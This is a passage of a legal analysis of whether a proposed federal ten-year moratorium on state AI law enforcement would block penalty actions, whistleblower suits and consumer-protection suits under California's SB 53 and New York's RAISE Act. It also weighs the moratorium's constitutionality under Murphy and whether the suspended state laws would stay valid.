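It is less certain whether the moratorium covers subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. If an attorney general used one only to find out whether a company had followed its frontier AI framework, the company could object that the state was preparing a suit it could not bring. The attorney general might reply that gathering information is not enforcement. The company probably has the better argument, since the subpoena would be compulsory and its only purpose would be to police the AI law. But the attorney general could often avoid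 the problem by investigating possible fraud, because the same test results and internal messages could be relevant to a fraud case.

A settlement depends on the threat of a lawsuit. A company would have little reason to pay to settle a claim that the state couldn't bring for ten years, and it could challenge the state's demand for payment as an attempt at enforcement. But if the company had settled before the ban and later broke its promises, the state could argue that it was enforcing a contract, and that SB 53 was only the background to it.

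### Whistleblower suits

SB 53 also added section 1107.1 to the California Labor Code to protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk.

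The employee can sue and ask the court for an immediate order against the developer. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. An appeal does not suspend an order in the employee's favour.

Whether the ban would stop these suits depends partly on who "enforces" a law when a private person sues. Cantwell's summary treats private suits as blocked. Its examples include a Washington State law that lets people sue over fabricated intimate images of themselves, although she acknowledges that the law's wording might exempt it. The Senate Commerce Committee memo also treats suits by people injured or defrauded by AI systems as blocked.

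The text gives this position some support. A private plaintiff needs a state court to order a remedy, and a court is part of the state. The phrase "civil liability" also most naturally brings to mind claims by injured people, which suggests the drafters expected the ban to affect such claims. The Supreme Court has read a similar federal law broadly. Under that law, no state may "enact or enforce" laws relating to airline prices, routes or services. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Court held that it blocked claims by members of a frequent-flyer programme under Illinois's consumer-fraud law, even though the plaintiffs were private individuals. The Court allowed their claims for breach of contract.

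The contrary reading starts from the moratorium's subject, "no State or political subdivision thereof", since an employee is neither. The House could have barred courts from hearing claims under a covered law, or barred anyone from bringing them. It also left out the word "enact", which appears in the airline statute. When Congress forbids a state to enact a law, a court can treat the law as displaced no matter who relies on it. A ban on enforcement by the state gives a court less reason to dismiss a case that the state did not bring.

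The two readings are closely matched for private suits in general. An employee suing under section 1107.1 can also argue that a rule against retaliation regulates how a company treats its staff, not AI models, which makes these suits more likely to survive than most. The section also allows administrative proceedings, which would be more vulnerable because state officials would be deciding whether to act against the developer.

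California employees could also rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older whistleblower law that covers workers in every industry. SB 53 expressly leaves it in place, including for employees whom the new section 1107.1 does not cover. The older law is in chapter 5, and California Labor Code's *Section 1103* (2021) makes violating that chapter a misdemeanor. Even if a court somehow decided that section 1102.5 regulated AI, the criminal-penalty exception would therefore give it some protection. SB 53 put section 1107.1 in a new chapter 5.1, to which that misdemeanor does not apply, so the same exception does not protect it.

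### Suits under general laws

An attorney general could also try to use SB 53 or the RAISE Act without suing under either. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, courts generally treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" business practice, which lawyers call "borrowing" the other statute. In New York, section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general seek court orders, restitution and damages when a business engages in repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. Both AI laws preserve rights and remedies under existing law.

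Suppose a company released a model without a transparency report during the ban. California's attorney general might sue under the Unfair Competition Law, arguing that the failure to publish a report was an unlawful practice. That law applies to every business, but the state could win only by proving that the company had breached SB 53, and any order would punish that breach or require the company to publish the report. A court would probably treat the suit as enforcement of SB 53. A New York suit that used section 63(12) to punish repeated breaches of the RAISE Act would have the same weakness.

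The exception for generally applicable laws wouldn't preserve the penalty suits, even on the supporters' reading. It protects a requirement only if the general law imposes it "in the same manner" on comparable non-AI systems, and makers of ordinary software do not have to publish transparency reports about catastrophic risk. Obernolte similarly told Privacy Daily that state rules on deceptive practices would remain enforceable "as long as they don't specifically target artificial intelligence".

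A suit that does not depend on the AI law has better prospects. If a company falsely tells the public that it ran a safety test, the state can allege deception without invoking SB 53. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a contributor to the collection by Hendrix, wrote that the moratorium's drafters did not intend to block general laws such as those against deception. Adam Thierer also expected such laws to survive, as did Jake Karr, a New York University law professor who opposed the moratorium.

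Venzke disagreed. He argued that a law can regulate something without singling it out, just as speed limits regulate trucks, bicycles and cars. On that view, consumer-protection law regulates AI whenever a state applies it to an AI company, and the rule of construction does not cover it because its primary purpose is not to promote AI. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports raised another problem with the exception for general laws. Much of what AI does has no non-AI equivalent, so a court may find no system with "comparable functions."

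Venzke's reading of the exception is strong, but a state may not need the exception. A law against lying to customers regulates what a company says, not AI models, even if the lie is about an AI model. Frazier and Thierer also expected that courts might resolve doubts in favour of state law by reading the ban to cover only laws aimed directly at AI. States would probably have tested the point anyway. McDermott Will & Emery's *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation* took a letter from 40 state attorneys general opposing the moratorium as a sign that they would try to keep enforcing their laws.

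A ban like the House moratorium might block only part of California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI. The claim that the company misled the public would probably survive. But if the state asked a court to restrict OpenAI's testing of dangerous models, the company could argue with some force that the order would regulate AI models, even though the state had sued under general laws.

General laws would not cover everything that SB 53 does. A developer that fails to send California a summary of the risks from internal use may not have deceived anyone, so the state would have trouble suing without relying on SB 53. At a House hearing in May 2025, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute testified more broadly that traditional consumer-protection law could not address every harm specific to AI.

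Local prosecutors could not sue under the Unfair Competition Law instead, because the moratorium also barred enforcement by any "political subdivision" of a state. Private plaintiffs such as the four nonprofit groups could try. If they based their claims on violations of SB 53, the companies would argue that the plaintiffs were enforcing an AI law, and the plaintiffs would answer that Congress had restrained only states and their subdivisions.

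## Whether Congress may forbid the suits, and how a court would decide

The House moratorium's wording covers penalty actions, so an attorney general who wanted to bring one during the ban would have to argue that Congress had no power to impose it. The Supreme Court has not decided whether Congress may stop states from enforcing a class of laws on a subject that Congress itself has not regulated. A court would probably uphold the ban as applied to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but only if it read the ban as giving developers a right rather than giving the states an order.

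### How the dispute would reach a court

If California sued a developer during the ban for concealing a fatal loss of control, the developer could plead the ban as a defence and ask the state court to dismiss the case. It would not need a federal statute authorising this defence, because the Supremacy Clause binds state judges directly. California would reply that the ban was unconstitutional, and the judge would have to rule on that before deciding whether the developer had broken SB 53.

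A developer that preferred a federal judge usually could not move the case to federal court. A defendant can make that move, called removal, only if the plaintiff could have filed the suit in federal court originally. That normally requires the plaintiff's own claim to rest on federal law. A penalty action rests on state law, and the developer would raise the federal ban only as a defence. In *Franchise Tax Board v. Construction Laborers Vacation Trust* (1983), which also began as a suit by a California agency in state court, the Supreme Court held that a federal defence does not justify removal even if both sides agree that it is the only real issue.

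Federal courts also hear disputes between citizens of different states, but a state is not a citizen of any state, so these suits don't qualify on that ground either. The courts recognise a few exceptions where a federal statute supplies the only possible claim, as in some disputes over employee benefits, but the House moratorium creates no federal claim to replace the state's. State judges would therefore rule on the defence, and the developer could normally ask the US Supreme Court to review their decision only after the state appeals ended.

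A developer could get into federal court by suing first. States are generally immune from private suits there, but since *Ex parte Young* (1908) a plaintiff has been able to sue the state official who is about to enforce an invalid law. In that case, railway shareholders sued in federal court to stop Minnesota's attorney general from enforcing limits on railway rates. An AI developer would likewise sue the attorney general and ask for an injunction against a penalty action. It would need to show that the threat of a penalty action was real, for example with a letter demanding payment.

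The developer would also need a "cause of action", which SCOTUSblog's *Foreclosing equitable relief under Medicaid Act* defines as the specific legal authority to bring a suit. In *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center, Inc* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Supremacy Clause does not supply one. It ruled five to four against companies providing in-home care to Medicaid patients, which had asked a federal court to make Idaho pay them higher rates. The Court explained that judges had created the *Ex parte Young* injunction and that Congress can take it away, even by implication. It found that Congress had done so in the Medicaid statute by letting the federal health secretary withhold money from a state that broke the rules and by setting a standard for rates too vague for judges to apply.

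The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid Reimbursement Rate Litigation* (2015), written a week after the decision, left open how much the ruling would matter outside Medicaid. The ruling probably would not stop an AI developer from seeking an injunction, because the House moratorium does not assign a federal agency to police the states, and judges can readily tell whether a state is suing under an AI law. The Supreme Court also reaffirmed that a court may issue an injunction when someone shows that federal law "immunizes him from state regulation". A developer would therefore have a stronger claim to an injunction if the ban gave it an immunity than if the ban only instructed state officials.

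A developer that waited for the attorney general to sue might lose its chance of a federal hearing. Under *Younger v. Harris* (1971) and later cases, federal courts usually refuse to interfere once a state has begun a civil enforcement case.

The federal government could also sue the state. It has brought such suits before, including *United States of America v. State of California et al* in 2018. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the Justice Department announced the AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 after President Trump ordered its creation, but his order did not identify existing federal statutes that clearly preempt state AI laws. An enforcement ban would give the task force such a statute.

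### The sports-betting case

Whoever sued first, the argument would center on *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal sports-betting law. Congress passed the law in 1992, when most states banned sports betting. The law made it unlawful for a state to "authorize by law" any such betting, exempted the few states that already allowed it, and let the US attorney general and the sports leagues sue to stop violations. It did not make sports betting a federal crime.

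New Jersey legalised sports betting in 2012, and the leagues won a court order against it. In 2014 the state tried again by repealing its own prohibitions for people aged 21 or over at racetracks and Atlantic City casinos. The leagues sued again and won in the lower courts. The Supreme Court reversed, with seven justices agreeing on the central point.

The Court first held that a state "authorizes" betting when it repeals a ban on it. The federal law therefore required New Jersey to keep a ban that its legislature wanted to repeal.

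It then considered whether Congress could require this. The Constitution lists Congress's powers, and the power to give orders to state governments is not among them. Under this limit, called the anti-commandeering rule, Congress may regulate private parties but may not command states directly. The Court had applied the rule in 1992 to a law that made states either take ownership of radioactive waste or regulate it on federal terms, and in 1997 to one that made local police run background checks on gun buyers. The leagues argued that those laws had told states to do something, while the betting law only told them what not to do. The Court called this distinction "empty". It reasoned that ordering a state to keep a betting ban intrudes no less than ordering it to pass one.

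The leagues and the federal government had another defence, which was that the law was ordinary preemption. The Court answered with a test that has two parts:

- The provision must exercise a power that the Constitution gives Congress. The Supremacy Clause does not count, since it only settles which law wins a conflict.
- The provision must be "best read as one that regulates private actors". It can do this by restricting what they do or by giving them rights.

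The betting provision failed the requirement that it regulate private actors, because it was only an order to New Jersey. A person who opened a betting shop would not have violated it, with or without the state's permission, and it gave nobody a federal right to take bets.

Congress often phrases preemption as a prohibition on states, so the Court had to explain why its test did not invalidate many older statutes. Its example was the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, whose ban on state airline laws it had applied in *American Airlines v. Wolens*. The Court warned against being misled by the phrasing and held that, in substance, the act gives airlines a federal right to engage in certain conduct, "subject only to certain (federal) constraints".

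### The case against the moratorium

The moratorium's critics argue that it resembles the betting law, not the airline law, and Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) makes the argument most fully. The moratorium addresses states and political subdivisions, without requiring anything of AI companies or granting them anything. The airline provision was part of a comprehensive federal scheme for the industry, so a court could see what rights airlines had under it. The article argues that every prohibition on state action leaves somebody freer, and that counting this incidental benefit as a federal right would erase the distinction between preemption and commandeering.

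Several other writers give more weight to the lack of federal AI rules. Goodman (2025), in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, argued that the provision was not preemption at all, because Congress had not regulated AI and was not proposing to. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, interpreted *Murphy* as requiring an associated federal scheme that regulates the private parties involved. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* similarly summarises the decision as allowing Congress to preempt state law only when it is directly regulating private actors.

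Their factual premise is sound. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026) found in March 2026 that no significant federal AI legislation or regulation had followed the administration's policy announcements. History also partly supports them. Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed a century of federal responses to new technologies and found that Congress does not usually displace state law without replacing it. For example, when Congress overrode Vermont's labelling rule for genetically modified food, it substituted a weaker federal one.

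Goodman also doubted that the moratorium met the other part of the test, which requires Congress to use one of its own powers. The obvious candidate is the power to regulate interstate commerce. She gave the example of a Tennessee law on educational AI products that a Tennessee company makes for Tennessee schools, where the interstate element is hard to find. This objection has little force for SB 53 and the RAISE Act because large frontier developers typically sell the same models across the country.

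### The case for it

Jared Riggs, a Yale law student, replied to the critics in *Moratoria After Murphy* on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog. He thought that broad preemption without any federal standard would be a bad idea but that Congress had the power to enact it. He argued that a ban cannot be unconstitutional merely because its grammatical subject is "no State", since the airline statute also tells states what they may not "enact or enforce". In his view, a court has to look at what the ban does for private parties.

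Riggs next disputed that preemption requires a federal regulatory scheme. The Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption provision because the accompanying scheme was too limited. In *Murphy*, the Court accepted that Congress can preempt by conferring a right, and a right can exist without a body of regulations. For instance, the Civil Rights Act of 1866 gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts as white citizens, without regulating how contracts were made.

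Riggs also considered a valid federal law that imposes labelling duties on drug companies and preempts state labelling rules. If Congress later repealed the duties but kept the preemption clause, Riggs thought, the clause would not become an order to the states. Riggs concluded that the federal duties had never been what made the clause valid. A critic could answer that the repeal does change something, because the clause once protected a national standard and now protects only the absence of state law. The example shows how odd the critics' rule would be, but it does not prove the rule wrong.

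The more persuasive argument is that a lack of federal rules for private companies is weak evidence that a provision commands the states, because adding such rules would not make a command constitutional. Congress regulated gun sales extensively when it ordered local police to run background checks, and the Court still struck down that order.

Riggs also relies on cases in which courts struck down state laws for burdening interstate commerce too heavily, even though Congress had passed nothing on the subject. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court rejected an Illinois rule requiring a particular kind of mudguard on trucks. If the Constitution alone can displace such a law, Riggs argued, Congress can surely do so by statute. These cases only partly support the argument, because in them a court weighs the burden of one state law against its benefits, whereas the moratorium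 would have disabled a whole category of laws without any such weighing.

Riggs then considered what right a moratorium gives anyone. This is hard to identify because Riggs was mainly describing a bar on new laws. Suppose California bans students from using AI to write essays, Congress then bars new state AI laws, and Montana later passes the same ban as California. California's law still applies and Montana's does not, so Congress has not given Americans a right to write essays with AI. Riggs answers that preemption often restricts certain kinds of state law rather than protecting conduct. Airlines, for example, have no absolute right to offer whatever services they like, since state laws against prostitution apply on board too. But they do have a right not to be subject to state laws of a particular kind, and a moratorium can give AI companies the same sort of right.

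The House text is easier to defend on this point because it applied to existing laws as well as new ones. California and Montana would both have been unable to enforce their essay laws for ten years, and a large frontier developer would have been free from state enforcement of covered AI laws anywhere in the country. That looks more like a federal right than a patchwork that depends on when each legislature acted.

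### Which argument is stronger

Riggs has the better argument about the need for a federal scheme. The airline law is the Supreme Court's own example of valid preemption, and Congress passed it to remove federal controls on fares and routes. It also barred states from replacing those controls with their own. Just Security points out that airlines remained under extensive federal regulation in other respects, but AI companies are also subject to federal law, such as the Federal Trade Commission Act's general ban on deceptive practices.

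| | 1992 betting law | Airline Deregulation Act | House moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| States may not | Authorise sports betting | Enact or enforce laws on airline rates, routes or services | Enforce laws regulating AI |
| Effect on private parties | None gained a right to take bets | Airlines gained freedom from those laws | Developers would escape state enforcement |
| Federal rules on the subject | No general ban on betting | Fare and route controls lifted, other airline rules kept | None specific to AI in the moratorium |
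| Supreme Court's view | An order to states, so invalid | Valid preemption | None |

The betting law required states to keep restricting people, while the moratorium would have required them to stop. Courts could therefore treat laws like the moratorium as conferring a right on private parties without allowing every ban on state action to pass the test. The anti-commandeering rule would still forbid Congress to make states pass, keep or administer restrictions on their residents.

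It would still protect some state laws that the moratorium covered. Goodman mentions a Texas bill requiring state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. A ban on enforcing that law would mostly stop a state from managing its own agencies, and it is hard to identify a private party whose rights the ban would protect. A court could hold the moratorium invalid for laws like this and still apply it to laws that regulate companies. But the Court in *Murphy* struck down the entire betting law, so a state would have some basis for arguing that the whole moratorium is invalid.

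The critics' strongest argument is that the Court's test requires the provision to be *best* read as regulating private actors. The House wrote that states may not enforce state AI laws, when it could have written that developers are immune from penalties under those laws. But courts normally prefer a reasonable reading that makes a statute constitutional over one that does not, which would favour finding an implied immunity. The Supreme Court did not need to apply that principle to the betting law, because the law was invalid on every reading the parties proposed. It has not explained what happens when the reading that would save a statute is plausible but not the most natural.

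Because the ban omits the word "enact", a state such as California could also argue that it is less like preemption and more like an instruction to the attorney general's office. The decision about background checks shows that the anti-commandeering rule protects executive officials as well as legislators. The developer could reply that a ban on enforcement alone intrudes less on the states than a ban on legislation, and that Congress should not lose its power by choosing the less intrusive ban. The developer's reply seems stronger, but no Supreme Court decision settles the question.

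Hung accepts that the moratorium would not have made states run a federal programme, but he expects courts to hesitate over a ban that creates "an empty field". He also cites *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), in which the Supreme Court required Congress to speak clearly before displacing core areas of state authority. That requirement might protect a state's consumer-protection law, because it is disputed whether the moratorium covers such laws. It would protect SB 53 less, because the moratorium's text covers laws regulating frontier AI models about as clearly as it covers anything.

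The closest precedent is probably the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from imposing certain taxes on internet access and electronic commerce. Hung writes that it survived judicial review largely because it reflected a coherent federal policy. Goodman considers it a poor comparison because it covered only taxes and initially lasted three years. She also notes that some scholars think *Murphy* would invalidate even that kind of ban. A court that struck down the AI moratorium solely for lacking a federal regulatory scheme would also cast doubt on the tax law, which is one reason to expect a narrower ruling.

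### Reading the ban as an immunity

The two sides disagree less about the Constitution than their strong language suggests. Just Security accepts that Congress could satisfy the anti-commandeering rule by creating an explicit right to engage in an activity. Riggs thinks the implied right is enough, but still advises Congress to enact a provision making all persons immune from civil liability under the state AI laws it wants to suspend. Writers who believe that preemption requires a full federal scheme might still object, but most of the uncertainty comes from the House's wording. The Senate's version, which attached conditions to federal money, raises separate questions.

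A court that wanted to uphold the House wording would therefore have good reason to read the missing immunity into it. "No State may enforce" would then give developers a ten-year federal right not to face state enforcement of a covered AI law. This largely removes the constitutional difficulty, because Congress would be protecting a private company, not giving the attorney general an order, and the Supremacy Clause requires judges to respect that protection. If California files a penalty action, the developer claims its immunity and the court dismisses the case. The same right would support an injunction under *Ex parte Young*.

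If the ban creates a right for the developer, the developer might be able to waive it, as people usually can with their own rights, and agree to pay a penalty during the ban, perhaps as part of a wider settlement. The developer's consent might make no difference if the ban is instead an order to the state.

The immunity could also affect suits by employees and other private plaintiffs, depending on how broadly a court defined it. Riggs's version is a right not to be *subject* to certain state laws, which would naturally protect a developer from anyone who relied on those laws. The House text supports a narrower right to be free from enforcement *by a state*, which would stop the attorney general but might leave private suits alone. A court trying to uphold the moratorium would need to recognize only the narrower right.

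A developer would take a risk by relying on the immunity before the courts had confirmed it. If it stopped publishing transparency reports and the Supreme Court later held the ban unconstitutional, the attorney general could seek penalties for the missing reports, subject to the deadline for suing. If the courts upheld the immunity, the attorney general could not seek penalties while the ban lasted, but state law might still require the developer to publish the reports.

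## Whether the state laws would stay valid while unenforceable

A valid enforcement ban would stop California and New York from suing, but developers would still need to know whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act bound them during the ban. A court could hold that the ban suspends only the remedy, so developers must still comply. It could instead hold that the ban also suspends the duty to comply, so nothing a developer does during the ban is a breach. It could also hold the state laws void, so the legislatures would have to pass them again once the ban ended.

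The House wording best supports reading the ban as suspending only the remedy. A court might find that the ban also suspends the duty to comply, more easily in California than in New York, because SB 53 contains a clause about preemption. It is very unlikely that either law would become void.

### The case for suspending only the remedy

The House moratorium forbade states to "enforce" their AI laws, but it did not declare those laws ineffective or excuse developers from obeying them. Congress has used much stronger wording elsewhere. For example, the federal law on employee benefits provides that it "shall supersede any and all State laws" relating to benefit plans.

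The time limit supports the same reading. A ten-year ban on enforcing a law makes sense only if the law still exists when the ban ends. The exception for criminal penalties also implies that the laws survive, since it lets a state enforce one provision of a statute while the ban blocks another.

Both opponents and supporters of the moratorium described it this way. Cantwell, who opposed it, wrote that it "expressly preempts states from enforcing their laws" but would not stop them from passing new ones, though she doubted they would bother. The American Innovators Network, an industry group that supported a pause, wrote in *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* that it would not "repeal or invalidate" state laws already in effect. The group also claimed that the pause would apply only to laws not yet implemented, but the House text contained no such limit.

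These descriptions are better evidence that the state laws would exist than that anyone would have to obey them, because a legislature can pass a law that binds nobody until later. SB 53 already gives smaller frontier developers duties that nobody can enforce, such as incident reporting. That is a reason to doubt the argument a developer might make that an unenforceable duty is not really a duty.

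### The case for suspending the duty

The argument that the ban would suspend developers' duty to obey state law comes from the constitutional defense of the ban. After *Murphy*, a court would probably uphold the ban only if it read the ban as giving developers a federal right. The scope of that right would determine whether they still had to obey state law.

If the right is Riggs's right not to be subject to certain state laws, a developer would have a federal right to release a model without a transparency report. California could not also require the report, because the Supremacy Clause puts the federal right above the state duty. A developer that published no report during the ban would have broken no law, and the end of the ban would not change that.

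A court could instead recognize only a right to be free from state enforcement. Diplomats have a similar right under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. They are immune from most lawsuits in the host country but must still respect its laws. If a diplomat's government waives the immunity, a court can hear a claim about something the diplomat did while immune.

This narrower right fits the word "enforce" better. But the Supreme Court described the airlines' right in *Murphy* as a right to engage in certain conduct, which sounds more like freedom from the duty itself, and a developer would rely heavily on that passage. The narrower reading is still somewhat more likely, because a court inferring a right that Congress did not write down has little reason to infer more than it needs to uphold the ban.

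### Why the ban would not make the laws void

The moratorium's ten-year limit implies that state laws would have stayed valid, since the limit would serve no purpose if the laws had ceased to exist. Some critics described the moratorium as if it would destroy them. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wrote that it aimed to "nullify" state efforts, and *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* (Sullivan, 2025) warned that it could "instantly wipe out dozens of state-level AI laws". These descriptions reasonably convey how little use the laws would have been for ten years, but they conflict with the time limit if read as accounts of the laws' legal status.

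They also conflict with how American law generally treats statutes. Only the legislature that passed a statute, or voters where a state constitution lets them, can repeal it. Congress can override a state law, but neither Congress nor the courts can remove it from the state's code, although news reports often say that a court has "struck down" a law.

Jonathan Mitchell's *The Writ-of-Erasure Fallacy* (2018) gives the fullest argument for this view of the courts. Mitchell is a former solicitor general of Texas who later helped design SB 8, the Texas abortion law that relied on private lawsuits. He argues that a court that finds a statute unconstitutional can only refuse to apply it in the case before it and order officials not to enforce it. On his account, the statute remains law, and officials may be able to enforce it again if a later court disagrees.

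Mitchell compares such a ruling to a president's instruction not to enforce a statute. People who break the statute while the instruction is in force risk prosecution under the next president. He argues that an injunction likewise does not legalize the forbidden conduct, and people who relied on it could face penalties if a court later lifts it. They might have other defenses, such as an expired statute of limitations.

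Mitchell's view is not settled law. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, people usually believe that an unconstitutional law is void for all purposes, as if the legislature had never enacted it. Mitchell himself quotes Supreme Court opinions that use this language, starting with *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803. *What Is The Effect Of The "Judgment" From Harper I?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that the Court's majority committed the same fallacy in *Moore v. Harper*, a 2023 case about North Carolina's congressional map.

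*The Truth of Erasure*, by three lawyers from the Ohio solicitor general's office, argues that courts do erase unlawful actions by federal agencies. But Congress authorized courts to "set aside" agency actions, so even if the paper is right, it does not show that anyone can erase a state statute.

The moratorium's effect does not depend on this dispute, because Mitchell and his opponents disagree about laws that a court has found unconstitutional. The moratorium would have been a federal statute that temporarily blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act, without any such finding. Courts addressed that situation in much older cases.

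### Dormant statutes that came back

Several statutes have come back into use after being unenforceable for decades. In 1918 Congress passed a minimum-wage law for women in the District of Columbia. The Supreme Court held it unconstitutional in 1923 but overruled that decision in 1937. Congress had never repealed the law, and the US attorney general advised that year that it was enforceable again. In *Jawish v. Morlet* (1952), a local appeals court agreed that Congress had not needed to pass the law again.

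Old abortion laws raised the same issue after the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Arizona's supreme court ruled in April 2024 that prosecutors could enforce the state's near-total ban from 1864, and the legislature repealed it within weeks. In 2025, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the state's later abortion laws had implicitly replaced its 1849 ban. A state law can therefore remain valid while federal law blocks its enforcement, but the legislature can still repeal it, expressly or by implication.

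The closest precedents concern bankruptcy. Congress passed a national bankruptcy act in 1867 and repealed it in 1878. While it was in force, people could not use state insolvency laws that conflicted with it. After the repeal, courts had to decide whether those laws were still valid.

In *Boedefeld v. Reed* (1880), California's Supreme Court decided that the state's insolvency law had stayed valid while the federal bankruptcy law suspended it. After Congress repealed the federal law, the defendants used the state law to clear debts they had run up before the repeal. Their creditor argued that the state law could not reach debts from the years of its suspension. Justice McKinstry rejected this, writing that a law "may subsist" even if nobody can use it for a time, and that the suspension had meant only that no one could start a case under the state law.

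California had passed another insolvency law in 1876, while the federal act was still in force. The same court held in *Lewis v. County Clerk* (1880) that a federal law does not prevent a state from passing its own law but "merely postpones its operation". The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Tua v. Carriere* (1886) that a state that passed a conflicting law during the federal act was in effect providing that its law would begin to operate when the act was repealed. In *Butler v. Goreley* (1892), the Court added that the repeal had "removed an obstacle" to a Massachusetts law, so the state did not need to re-enact it.

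SB 53 and the RAISE Act both became law after July 2025, when the moratorium would have begun. Under *Lewis* and *Tua*, passing them after that date would not have made them void.

A law can even have some effect while it is suspended. *In re Wright*, decided in 1899 by the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, concerned a county that wanted priority over other creditors for money a bankrupt owed it for convict labor. The federal act then in force gave priority to debts that had priority under the "laws of the states". The court held that the state's suspended insolvency law still counted as one of those laws.

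The bankruptcy cases are strong evidence against the view that the moratorium would have made state laws void. They are weaker evidence that state duties would have continued, for two reasons. The bankruptcy act replaced the state systems with a federal one, whereas the moratorium, as Fu and Phillips-Robins point out, offered no replacement. And insolvency laws mainly gave debtors a benefit, while SB 53 punishes companies. A court may be willing to clear a debt from the suspended years but reluctant to find that a company broke a law while it was suspended.

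One line of cases involves something closer to a breach. The Maine decision *In re Damon* (1879) drew on earlier rulings that applied the restrictions in a revived insolvency law to a debtor's conduct "although the acts occurred during its suspension". Those debtors risked losing the chance to clear their debts, which is less severe than a civil penalty, but the courts still held them to rules that had been dormant when they acted.

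### Constitutional rulings and temporary statutes

The revival of the minimum-wage law and the abortion bans is an imperfect guide to what would happen after a temporary enforcement ban. When the Supreme Court overrules a decision, it concludes that the earlier court was wrong and that the Constitution never blocked the law, which is why Mitchell thinks people who relied on the earlier decision can face penalties. The expiry of a ten-year federal ban would not imply that the ban was a mistake. Congress would have validly changed the law for those ten years, and any rights the ban gave developers during that time would have been real.

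A developer could therefore be safer under a temporary statute than under a court ruling. If the ban suspended the duty to disclose, the developer's silence during those years would remain lawful after the ban ended. If the ban suspended only the remedy, the developer would have been temporarily protected from lawsuits but would have had no right to stay silent.

The state law would be more secure under a temporary federal ban on enforcement than after a ruling that it was unconstitutional. No court would have held that California lacked the power to pass it, and the ban would have a scheduled end date. After a constitutional ruling, a state may wait fifty years for a reversal or never get one.

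The Supreme Court had held that the Constitution prevented states from banning sales of imported liquor in its original packaging. In August 1890, Congress passed a statute that allowed states to apply their own laws to this liquor. *In re Rahrer* (1891) held that the liquor then became subject to existing state laws, so Kansas did not have to pass its prohibition again.

### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

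The Internet Tax Freedom Act began as a three-year moratorium in 1998. Like the House moratorium, it opens with the words "No State or political subdivision thereof". It made an exception for taxes on internet access that states were already enforcing.

The tax act, however, provides that no state shall "impose" the taxes, and its definition of a tax includes a seller's obligation to collect one. If a state cannot impose a tax, nobody owes it, so a customer who paid no tax on internet access in 1999 did not owe back taxes when the moratorium ended. The act therefore suspended the duty itself. The House could likewise have barred states from imposing requirements on AI developers. It chose "enforce" instead, which supports the argument that the duty to comply would have continued.

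The tax act also shows that a temporary moratorium can become permanent. Congress extended the act's moratorium repeatedly. It lapsed in November 2003, but Congress renewed it 13 months later, retroactively to the date of the lapse. Congress made it permanent in 2016, and the exception for older taxes on internet access ended in 2020. A state that kept a dormant AI law, expecting to enforce it in 2035, would run the risk that Congress would extend the AI moratorium or make it permanent too.

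### The preemption clause in SB 53

Section 5(e) of *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) provides that the act "shall not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". If a ban on lawsuits counts as preemption, a developer could argue that California itself had lifted the act's duties. If that argument succeeded, the state would have no breach to sue over, even if Congress had meant to block only the lawsuits.

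The first step in that argument is fairly strong. Lawyers often use "preempt" for a bar on enforcement, as Cantwell did, and the constitutional defense of the ban depends on treating it as preemption. California could argue that the ban was an unconstitutional order to the state rather than preemption, but if it lost, it could hardly claim that a ban upheld as preemption fell outside section 5(e).

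The words "to the extent" are harder to apply. A court could decide that Congress had preempted only the state's power to sue. Only that part of SB 53 would then stop applying, and the duties to publish a frontier AI framework and report incidents would remain.

Supreme Court precedent shows that a state law can stay valid when the state loses one way of enforcing it. In 2005 New York's attorney general asked several national banks for information about their lending, to find out whether they had broken the state's fair-lending laws. A federal banking regulator, which had a rule against this kind of state enforcement, and a banking trade group sued to stop the request. The Congressional Research Service (2011) explains that the Court let the state bring lawsuits under its "non-preempted" laws but did not let it use administrative subpoenas. The state's fair-lending laws therefore still applied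 to the banks.

But the decision also gives developers some help. In *Cuomo v. The Clearing House Association*, Justice Scalia (2009) thought it odd that the regulator's rule would leave state laws valid but stop states from enforcing them, and he treated this as a reason to doubt the rule. "The bark remains, but the bite does not," he wrote. A judge who shared that view might prefer to hold that all of SB 53 was suspended. The judge would have less freedom to reject the idea of a valid but unenforceable law if Congress had chosen that result, since *Cuomo* involved an agency's interpretation of a much older statute.

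Developers could also argue that section 5(e) must do more than restate federal preemption, since a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law whether or not the state agrees. On this argument, California chose to withdraw the act, including its duties, wherever Congress had intervened. The state could answer that legislatures often include such clauses as reassurance. It could also cite section 5(b), which tells courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and argue that lifting every duty because of a ban on lawsuits would defeat those purposes.

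California probably has the better argument, because "to the extent" most naturally limits the clause to whatever federal law displaces. A possible middle position is that the duties remain but section 5(e) disables the whole penalty section, so a breach during the ban would be unlawful but would never carry a penalty.

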